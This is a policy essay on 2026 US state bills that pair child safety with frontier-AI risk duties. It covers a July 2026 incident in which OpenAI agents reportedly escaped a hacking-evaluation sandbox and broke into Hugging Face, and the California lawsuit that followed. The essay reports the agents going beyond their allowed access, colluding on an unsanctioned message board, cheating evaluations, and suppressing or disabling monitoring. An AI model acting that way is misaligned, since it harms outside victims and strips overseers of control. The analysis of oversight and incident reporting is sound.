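Fiefia presented the bill with help from the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that advocates rules against severe AI risks. Most of the supporters who spoke after them came from groups such as Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

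One of the two opponents on record was Andrew Wood of TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. Cabrera reports his objection that the bill "improperly conflates" technical requirements for frontier models with child safety, which depends on the whole system a user deals with. The bill partly avoids this problem by keeping the plans in separate sections with separate definitions. Wood was more persuasive in saying that the subjects are distinct, but a legislature can put distinct duties in one statute. He would have needed to show which provisions became unworkable because the duties were combined.

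The White House then told the Utah Senate majority leader in a February 12 letter that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable," according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*. The letter gave no legal reason. An unnamed source told Axios that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had not offered any change that would satisfy them.

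If the White House objected only to the public safety plan, it could have asked Fiefia to delete that plan and keep the child protection plan. If the source is right that officials proposed no such change, then including child protection did not save the public safety plan, which may have caused both plans to fail.

The bill reached the House floor on February 5, according to a tracker run by the advocacy group Better Utah. The House "circled" it, Utah's term for putting a bill on hold, and sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3. The full House never voted on it, and the clerk later struck the enacting clause, which formally ends a bill that has not passed.

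The Dossier, which opposed HB 286, credits the White House with stopping it. That is plausible, because no committee member had voted against the bill. But the bill was on the floor a week before the letter, and legislatures often let bills die without outside pressure. The letter shows that the administration wanted to stop the bill, but not that the bill would otherwise have passed.

### Nebraska's replacement

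Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083, the Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026), made the link to consumer law explicit by opening with the words "relating to consumer protection." Its findings give separate reasons for addressing catastrophic risk and child safety. Experts in the industry had warned of catastrophic risks, and "recent events" had shown that AI could seriously endanger minors. The findings therefore include both evidence of a hazard and evidence of harm, without treating either as proof of the other.

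Nebraska's bill also avoided the gap in Utah's child-safety provisions by giving large frontier developers duties on catastrophic risk and large chatbot providers duties on risks to children. A chatbot provider needed only $25 million in annual revenue to count as large, so the bill could have reached companies that build popular chatbots without training frontier models. As in Utah, only frontier developers had duties on model weight security, internal use and evasion of oversight. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for a developer and $50,000 for a chatbot provider.

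The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee heard LB 1083 on February 9 together with LB 1185, which covered only chatbots. The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered* reports that nobody testified against either bill. Storer spoke of teenagers who had taken their lives with a chatbot's encouragement. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project argued that legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules, so they should let developers write their own and hold them to their promises.

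The committee then voted 7 to 0, with one member absent, to advance LB 1083 with an amendment that deleted its entire text, including every frontier rule. The vote therefore doesn't show that the committee supported those rules. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), the amendment substituted LB 939, another senator's chatbot bill. That bill would have made chatbot platforms put users' psychological well-being ahead of profit, required age verification, kept minors away from humanlike features and allowed private lawsuits.

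The substitute died as well. The legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

Legislators meanwhile added the provisions of LB 1185 to LB 525, a farm-data privacy bill that the committee's chairman, Mike Jacobson, had introduced at the governor's request. All 49 senators voted for LB 525, as the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* shows, and the governor signed it on April 14, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026).

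LB 1083 and LB 1185 both responded to chatbots that harm minors. LB 1083 would have required companies to look for risks, have outsiders assess them, publish the results before using a new model, and report incidents. As introduced, LB 1185 instead set rules for how chatbots behaved: they had to disclose that they were artificial, refer suicidal users to crisis services, avoid sexual content with minors, and not use certain rewards to keep them engaged. A company could meet most of those requirements without studying its model. Emily Allen of Tech Nebraska, an industry association, supported LB 1185 because it allowed no private lawsuits and did not automatically make developers liable for what others did with their products.

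The outcome in Nebraska was close to Leicht's forecast that negotiators would cut catastrophic risk from a joint bill first. The Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance testified for both LB 1083 and the chatbot bill that replaced it, so they lost little in the substitution, while the Secure AI Project lost all the provisions on catastrophic risk. The committee gave no reason in its statement, but it also discarded the child protection duties Storer had proposed, which suggests that it preferred a different way of regulating chatbots and wasn't just removing the frontier AI provisions.

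### Illinois and Tennessee

In Illinois, the frontier rules survived but the child-safety rules did not. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, filed HB 4705, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, on January 29. The bill went to a House committee in March and returned to the Rules Committee later that month without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026).

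Bills under this title could be stricter than Utah's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have forbidden a large developer to use or deploy a frontier model, even internally, if doing so posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk." This ban, which went well beyond transparency, was in the half of the bill that rested on forecasts. The child-safety half would have required large chatbot providers to write and follow a plan for assessing and reducing risks to children, but it would not have forbidden companies to offer a chatbot that posed an unreasonable risk to them.

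Didech was still promoting HB 4705 that spring. *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (The Center Square, 2026) reports that Anthropic supported the bill and that Didech told lawmakers chatbots had encouraged several children to kill themselves. But on May 27 the House passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill he was also sponsoring. The vote was 110 to 0, after 52 to 5 in the Senate (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

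The framework, audit and incident report provisions of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is now called, all concern catastrophic risk and include no counterpart to HB 4705's child protection duties. Tobey and colleagues also did not count Illinois among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September, so its position is roughly the reverse of Nebraska's.

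Illinois lawmakers had both a combined bill and a frontier-only bill before them from the start, so it would be wrong to describe SB 315 as HB 4705 without the child-safety provisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a frontier bill with SB 315's eventual title on February 3, five days after Didech filed HB 4705.

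Supporters of SB 315 openly based their case on potential harm. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen called for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs." Her one use of consumer harm was a warning, reported by Schweikert, that lawmakers should not repeat their hands-off approach to social media. This argument about timing gives legislators a reason to act early without treating injuries to teenagers as evidence about biological weapons.

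Tennessee's combined bill got the furthest of the four. HB 1898 had fifteen Republican sponsors and one Democrat, and the House passed it 94 to 0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate had sent its own version back to committee a day earlier, and the bill went no further.

The White House was also involved in Tennessee, though less bluntly than in Utah. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) relies on an account from Doris, who told a state advisory council that the administration had reviewed the bill and the text included its feedback. Amendments had limited the bill to larger companies, exempted chatbots in video games and customer service, and narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. StateScoop could not establish which of these came from the White House. If Doris is right, the administration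 did not treat every combined bill as "unfixable," so its position in Utah was not a fixed rule.

Tennessee's legislators were also cautious about regulating chatbots. The *Research Plan* of the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, or TACIR (2026), reports that the only chatbot restriction to pass that session bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals. Legislators turned two other bills into requests for studies. One of those bills would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI in a way that might lead it to encourage suicide, a rare example of a child-safety concern leading to a proposed rule on training itself. So the failure of HB 1898 can't be blamed entirely on its frontier AI provisions.

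### The smuggling charge

A headline in The Dossier accuses activists of using children "to smuggle AI regulation into red states." The article calls the child-safety language in HB 286 "window dressing" on a copy of SB 53 and treats LB 1083 as part of the same campaign.

The bills did little to hide their catastrophic-risk provisions behind child safety. HB 286's official summary describes it as a bill on "frontier artificial intelligence models," and its public safety plan comes before its child protection plan. LB 1083's findings mention catastrophic risk before children. The Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent*, in which Storer explained her purposes to the committee, names risks to "public safety and children." The press release in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, which includes statements from the Secure AI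 Project and the youth advocacy group Encode AI, says the largest companies should disclose how they manage both kinds of risk.

The best reason for a joint bill is that the same companies can create both risks. OpenAI runs a chatbot that millions of teenagers use and trains models that can break into computer networks. If a state wants safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection from OpenAI on both subjects, one statute is cheaper to administer and easier to comply with than two. This argument is strong for companies like OpenAI but weak for a start-up that rents its model from another company, which is why Nebraska needed its second category.

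The charge is stronger as a criticism of emphasis. Fiefia opened with a teenager's death, and Storer spoke of teenage suicides. A committee member who heard the testimony but didn't read the text could easily have thought that most of the bill was about chatbots, although the catastrophic-risk plan was the more demanding one.

The critics' best evidence is the sponsors' use of the federal exception for child safety. Storer told her committee that LB 1083 complied with President Trump's executive order on state AI laws because the order lets states regulate AI as it relates to minors. Doris said much the same about the Tennessee bill, citing its focus on child safety and transparency. That may be right for the child protection plans, but the exception is hard to apply to a duty to guard model weights against theft, which needed a separate exception and had none.

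Still, even proof that supporters used child safety to get frontier AI rules passed wouldn't settle whether the rules were justified. People who mainly fear catastrophe can write a sound child-safety clause, and good evidence of a hazard still supports a frontier AI duty even if its supporters preferred to talk about child safety.

### The exception for children in federal policy

Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed his advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt state laws conflicting with the administration's policy. The order exempted otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own use of AI from the proposed preemption, but it made no exception for laws on frontier models.

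The exception was narrower than many people assumed, since it limited only what the advisers could propose to Congress. According to slides by the law firm FKKS (2026), an executive order of this kind doesn't preempt state laws by itself. The slides, from that spring, also report no movement from the task force. The op-ed in Deseret News says the White House "abruptly reneged" on a compromise when it attacked HB 286, because the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had also said the administration would not use its new powers against child-safety rules. The letter to Utah preempted nothing, so it did not break the order's terms. But it showed state legislators that including a child protection plan would not keep the White House from opposing the rest of a bill.

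The exception also gave states a reason to keep the subjects apart, because a chatbot law was more likely to survive federal preemption if it covered only chatbots. This may have influenced some of the year's choices, although nobody gives it as a reason in the records of the four combined bills.

Congress has mostly dealt with child safety and catastrophic risk in different bills, sometimes from the same sponsors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced two separate bills in the fall of 2025. The GUARD Act would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to submit to testing by the Department of Energy before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying without complying. The bills rest on different evidence,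 regulate different companies and provide different remedies.

Child-safety legislation has a longer history. The Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about social media, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but never got a vote in the House. Its central provision was a duty of care, which required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and suicidal behavior. In December 2025, House Republicans introduced their own version without the duty of care, as part of a package of children's bills.

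Senate talks in 2026 covered both a duty of care for AI and a power to block releases. A duty of care is one of the few legal ideas that could easily cover both child safety and catastrophic risk, because it is based on the harm a company could foresee, and the precautions it requires vary with the danger. A power to block releases is much harder to justify by pointing to children's injuries, because a chatbot that is bad for teenagers can usually be kept from teenagers alone. Blocking a release also stops adults and businesses from using the model, so the government would need evidence of a danger serious enough to justify that loss.

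Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act comes closer to a combined bill. Her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) presents it as a way to turn the White House's national AI framework into law, with protecting children among its aims. The Dossier complained that the draft's language resembled that of the state bills, and said its sources gave the draft almost no chance of passing.

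The most detailed frontier proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds as in the state laws. The frameworks would cover weight security and internal use, including models that get around oversight, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Apart from the penalty, these provisions closely resemble SB 53. The draft's supporters cited national security, workers and innovation, but said little about child safety.

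In exchange, the draft would for three years preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

The distinction between development and deployment would divide a statute like HB 286. The public safety plan deals with thresholds, unreleased weights and models in development, so federal law would probably replace it. The child protection plan applies when a company puts a model into a chatbot, which looks like deployment, so it would probably survive. Rules that protect children at an earlier stage would be more likely to be replaced. Tennessee's proposed felony for harmful training is plainly about development, and so is a rule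 to keep abuse images out of training data. The distinction therefore protects most existing chatbot laws but could block some of the child-safety rules that most resemble frontier rules.

AI safety advocates were divided over the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption, arguing that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake." Both men cited the states' record of protecting families as a reason to let states keep regulating AI. This argument supports a state's power to pass frontier rules without justifying any particular rule.

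Days before the draft appeared, Trump signed another order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order did not mention children or Congress. That same week, TACIR judged that Congress had passed no significant legislation on AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, is arguably an exception. It addressed a harm that teenagers were already suffering, and it passed with almost no opposition.

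### Helped, displaced or made no difference

Child safety seems to have helped frontier AI duties get a hearing in states where they had little support before. By July 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws, and Democrats controlled all three legislatures. Bills that combined child safety with similar frontier duties passed a Utah committee and the Tennessee House, both with Republican majorities, with no votes against. Parents' groups gave most of the supporting testimony in Utah.

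But Republicans don't always need that encouragement. No Republican in the Illinois House voted against SB 315, which had no child protection plan. Supporters of the combined bills also had polls, but these are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The release in Utah Policy reports that 90 percent of Utah voters favored making developers adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children." People who cared only about children or only about catastrophe would have said yes, so the result can't show whether mentioning children won any support for the rest. To find out, a pollster would have to split the sample randomly and ask one half about frontier duties with the reference to children and the other half without it.

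The most literal displacement happened in Nebraska, where a committee deleted the frontier rules and wrote a chatbot bill in their place. It is unclear whether the legislature would have passed a frontier bill without the chatbot alternative. Utah is a poor example because the child protection plan failed along with the public safety plan.

Four failures are also weak evidence about whether combining the subjects is a mistake, because most bills fail. The Future of Privacy Forum counted about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, and only about a dozen states ended up with companion chatbot laws. If each combined bill had a 10 percent chance of passing, and the outcomes were independent, all four would fail about two times in three. Even if each had a 40 percent chance, all four would fail about one time in eight. The outcomes also weren't really independent, since the Secure AI Project worked on at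 least three of the bills and the White House took an interest in at least two.

Illinois comes closest to a fair comparison, because its legislature considered both designs in the same session and Didech sponsored one of each. The frontier-only bill, SB 315, passed, and the combined bill, HB 4705, never left committee. But the bills differed in more than their treatment of children. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 throughout, legislators amended it to satisfy Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, and it did not include the ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" that appeared under HB 4705's title. Any of these differences could explain why SB 315 passed.

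## The Hugging Face attack and California's suit against OpenAI

By July 2026, all four bills that combined child safety with catastrophic risk had failed. That month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents could hack, which is the kind of capability test that frontier rules encourage.

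According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company used only internally and did not intend to release. Customers could not use it, and no chatbot law covered it.

The main outside account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

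The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report covers June 26 to July 13, although according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from July 7. Outsiders know this much largely because OpenAI chose to let the investigators in.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers, and days later it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data, KQED reported. They also got into systems belonging to others, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No one has reported a physical injury. On June 27, a monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue.

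### Why SB 53 did not require a report

OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, but SB 53 did not require it to tell anyone. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes "death or bodily injury," and a break-in at one software company fell far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The category for a model that deceives its developer does not require injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." That exclusion does not seem to cover OpenAI's test, which OpenAI designed to elicit hacking, not deception, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. A better reason the category might not apply is that a model can break through a technical barrier without deceiving its developer.

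A later disclosure fits the category more closely. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deception in the course of ordinary work, SB 53 might have required OpenAI to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, though not to the public.

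So SB 53 applies before harm when it makes a company plan, and mostly after harm when it makes a company report. Utah's HB 286, which borrowed most of its structure from SB 53, would have required reports earlier:

| Event | SB 53 | HB 286 (never enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | If it causes death or bodily injury, or shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
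| Deceiving the developer to evade controls | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test for such deception | The same |
| Harm on a catastrophic scale | Always | Always |

Under Utah's bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack within 15 days, assuming the prototype was large enough to count as a frontier model. The bill lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the routes to catastrophe, and the July attack was a small-scale example. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk had "materially increased," and if it wanted to stay silent, it could have argued that its agents were only looking for material about a test.

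HB 286 provided for early warning about models, but its child-safety provisions came closer to waiting for injury. A company had to report a child safety incident only after its chatbot had treated a minor in a way that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a human did it. A harmful conversation that an employee stopped in time might not have qualified.

### Reporting near misses

Aviation shows why a regulator would want to hear about an incident that killed nobody. In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which crews from any airline could report close calls.

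AI companies have also had close calls. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Investigators would try to find out what led an agent to misbehave and how its training and operating conditions produced that tendency, which can't be learned from counting break-ins.

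California law already requires companies that are hacked to disclose certain data breaches. If the agents took customers' personal data, Hugging Face could have to give notice even though OpenAI, whose agents took the data, had no report to file under the frontier AI law.

Near-miss reporting works best when people are not afraid to report. NASA removes names from the aviation safety reports it receives, and pilots who report an unintentional mistake usually avoid a penalty. Lawsuits discourage reporting. The most damaging number in California's complaint against OpenAI came from OpenAI itself, and other developers have probably noticed. A legislature could reduce the problem by making near-miss reports inadmissible in court while leaving companies liable for the harm they cause.

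### What the other states did

Most states had no frontier AI law when the attack happened, so their attorneys general turned to consumer protection statutes. On August 3, fifteen of them, all Republicans, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter drafted by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The signatories included the attorneys general of Utah and Nebraska, whose legislatures had failed to pass frontier AI bills a few months earlier.

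The letter argues that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and that its inability to control its models may pose an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm." It asks OpenAI to preserve documents and protect whistleblowers. It also asks the company to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it can show that it runs them "in a controlled and responsible way."

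That last request shows how testing frontier models for dangerous abilities can conflict with keeping the tests safe. The evaluations produce evidence of hazards, and a developer that stopped them would know less about what its models could do. But in July the test itself created the danger. A duty to test for hacking is therefore incomplete without a duty to contain the test, and an attorney general thinking about consumers saw the need for containment more readily than the need for testing.

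Alabama followed with a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is investigating possible violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. It quotes Attorney General Steve Marshall as saying that people's worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical." Marshall, then, saw the incident as a predicted harm that had now occurred and that the state's existing law could address.

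*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" the model, which it had not. The mistake matters because many consumer statutes, like Florida's, cover only what a company advertises, offers or distributes. A state with such a statute may find it easier to challenge OpenAI's promises about safety than its testing.

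### California's claims

Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses them of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards the public needed. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

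Everything in the complaint is an allegation. The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He says similar incidents have since come to light, including one in which agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to describe all the incidents it knew of and answered his subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

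The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, the four nonprofits that sued five developers on November 12 cite reports of companies investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. Some of these may be serious attacks and others trivial, and a company that counts them carefully will look worse than one that doesn't.

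The claim about misleading statements is probably the easiest to prove. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, when it was not following its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report on the complaint, adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to build the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

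Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show that such statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. So this claim does not depend on the harm to Hugging Face, which serves mainly as evidence that the statements were untrue. The June 27 alert helps OpenAI by showing that it had monitoring that worked, but it also helps the state by showing that no one stopped the test in response.

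A frontier law can strengthen this type of claim. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so a state can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. It also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each breach of the framework, compared with $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. One plausible reason for using the older law is that it also lets a judge order the company to change its conduct.

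A business practice also violates the Unfair Competition Law if it is unfair or breaks another law. Computer crime statutes are the obvious candidates for that other law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would likely have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that statute requires intent, and no one told the models to break into another company. Courts have not settled whether a company intends what its AI agents do.

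Unfairness requires no such intent. California courts have used several tests for it, one of which weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, much as federal law does. OpenAI could correctly say that testing a model's hacking ability is very useful. The state would have a strong case, however, if it weighed the harm against only the benefit of not containing the model adequately during testing, which is some time and money saved.

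The case therefore counts against the view that consumer protection stops at the released product, at least as a description of the law. California's general statute reached sandboxes and monitoring inside a developer, but it did so because it covers any "business act or practice," and the victim was a technology company. The suit didn't need an injury to a child or an ordinary consumer, and such an injury wouldn't have helped it much.

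### Whether AI development can be a public nuisance

Public nuisance is Bonta's most ambitious claim. In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A polluted river is a typical example but a break-in at one company is not, so the state has to argue that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the danger of agents interfering with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions.

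California courts have extended public nuisance law before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply the doctrine to opioids, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. OpenAI does control its test environment, and in that respect it is more like a factory with a leaking tank, which nuisance law is meant to cover, than a company that once sold a harmful product.

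Lead paint had already poisoned large numbers of children, whereas no agent has shut down a power grid. Courts do sometimes stop a nuisance before it hurts anybody, though. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine, because the ground would probably sink and let the waste escape. One judge wrote separately that courts should accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. The FTC's commissioners reasoned similarly in *LabMD*, but a California judge doesn't have to follow either opinion.

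If the judge requires a catastrophe to be probable, the nuisance claim will likely fail. Bonta can improve his chances by defining the nuisance as repeated break-ins at other people's computers, because the alleged 80 losses of control make those much easier to predict.

### What a judge could order

Bonta wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties and the profits from the allegedly risky practices. The penalties could be small. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. Penalties for misleading statements could be far higher, since courts may count every communication as a separate violation.

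The injunction could matter most. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court restrain a company that has engaged, engages or "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so a judge could require containment and monitoring in tests that OpenAI has not yet run. The order would have to be more specific than the FTC's order in LabMD, and a requirement for "adequate safeguards" would be too vague. A judge could instead forbid hacking tests with the safeguards off on any machine that has a path to the internet, require a named employee to watch each test with authority to stop it, and have an outside firm check the arrangements every year.

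Such an order would resemble a frontier rule but be worse in some ways. A judge would write it from evidence chosen by two opposing parties, and it could become outdated as models improve. It would also bind only OpenAI. According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to safeguards it had strengthened since July.

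Pusateri's objection is a weak legal defense because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although most other tugs didn't have them either. But as a policy argument, the objection favors frontier rules. If every major developer loses control of agents during tests, a statute that covers all of them makes more sense than an order against only the developer that was caught.

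The nonprofits are asking for much more. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. They too rely on the July attack, as well as on the companies' statements about themselves. For example, Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That supports the argument that damages cannot control the largest harms, but it does not show how likely those harms are.

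### Without the break-in

Bonta could probably have sued even if OpenAI had caught its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The deception claim would have been almost as strong, because it depends on whether OpenAI's practices matched its promises. The unfairness claim would have been weaker, because there would have been no harm to a victim to weigh against the value of the test, and the nuisance claim would have relied entirely on predicted harm.

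Getting evidence would have been the bigger obstacle. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report an escape that hurt nobody, and OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert. OpenAI learned how far its agents had gone only after Hugging Face detected them. If Hugging Face had not noticed, the state might never have known there was anything to investigate. The law did not strictly require the state to wait for an injury, but in practice the state had to, and better incident reporting would have shortened the wait.

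People who would regulate only after demonstrated harm can fairly point out that waiting did little damage this time. Hugging Face recovered, several states began investigating within weeks, and officials now have a real failure to study. But the attack also meets their standard for acting on risks once they are "known", which leaves them little reason to oppose containment and monitoring rules for hacking tests.

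Bonta presents the case as ordinary product safety. "Whether it's a car or a toy," he said at his press conference, nobody should "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," according to Barmann. Because he includes testing, his argument differs from the one about car seats. A crash test protects children from a bad seat and endangers nobody outside the laboratory. A closer comparison is a carmaker trying out experimental brakes on a public road, where the test itself could hurt people.

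### A small harm as evidence of a large one

Safety engineers have long argued about whether minor accidents predict major ones. Minor accidents are useful evidence about major ones only if they share a cause. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. But BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion in 2005 killed 15 workers. Preventing slips and falls had done nothing about the equipment that failed.

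Several conditions made the July attack possible: a model had the skill to break into a real company, the sandbox did not contain it, hundreds of agents worked together, and nobody stopped them after a warning. Agents that shut down a hospital would need all or most of the same conditions, as well as a reason to target it. According to OpenAI's account in KQED, the models went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the answers to their test, which a hospital would not have. One incident cannot show whether training will give future agents more dangerous aims.

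The attack is poor evidence about other dangers. It does not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager. It also reveals little about how well OpenAI protects its weights from theft, although the agents' administrator-level access to the company's systems, if that allegation is true, is a reason to check. Gabriel Weil's proposal would increase the damages for a smaller injury to account for the larger danger it revealed, but a jury would still have to decide which larger danger this attack revealed.

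None of the 80 alleged losses of control ended in catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, a rough calculation puts that chance between zero and about 3.7 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. At 1 percent per incident, another 80 would carry a 55 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The models are also becoming more capable, so the past incidents may understate the danger of the next ones. A legislature that doesn't know where the risk lies between zero and 3.7 percent has good reason to require better sandboxes and someone watching them, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. It would need stronger evidence to halt development, which the nonprofits want.
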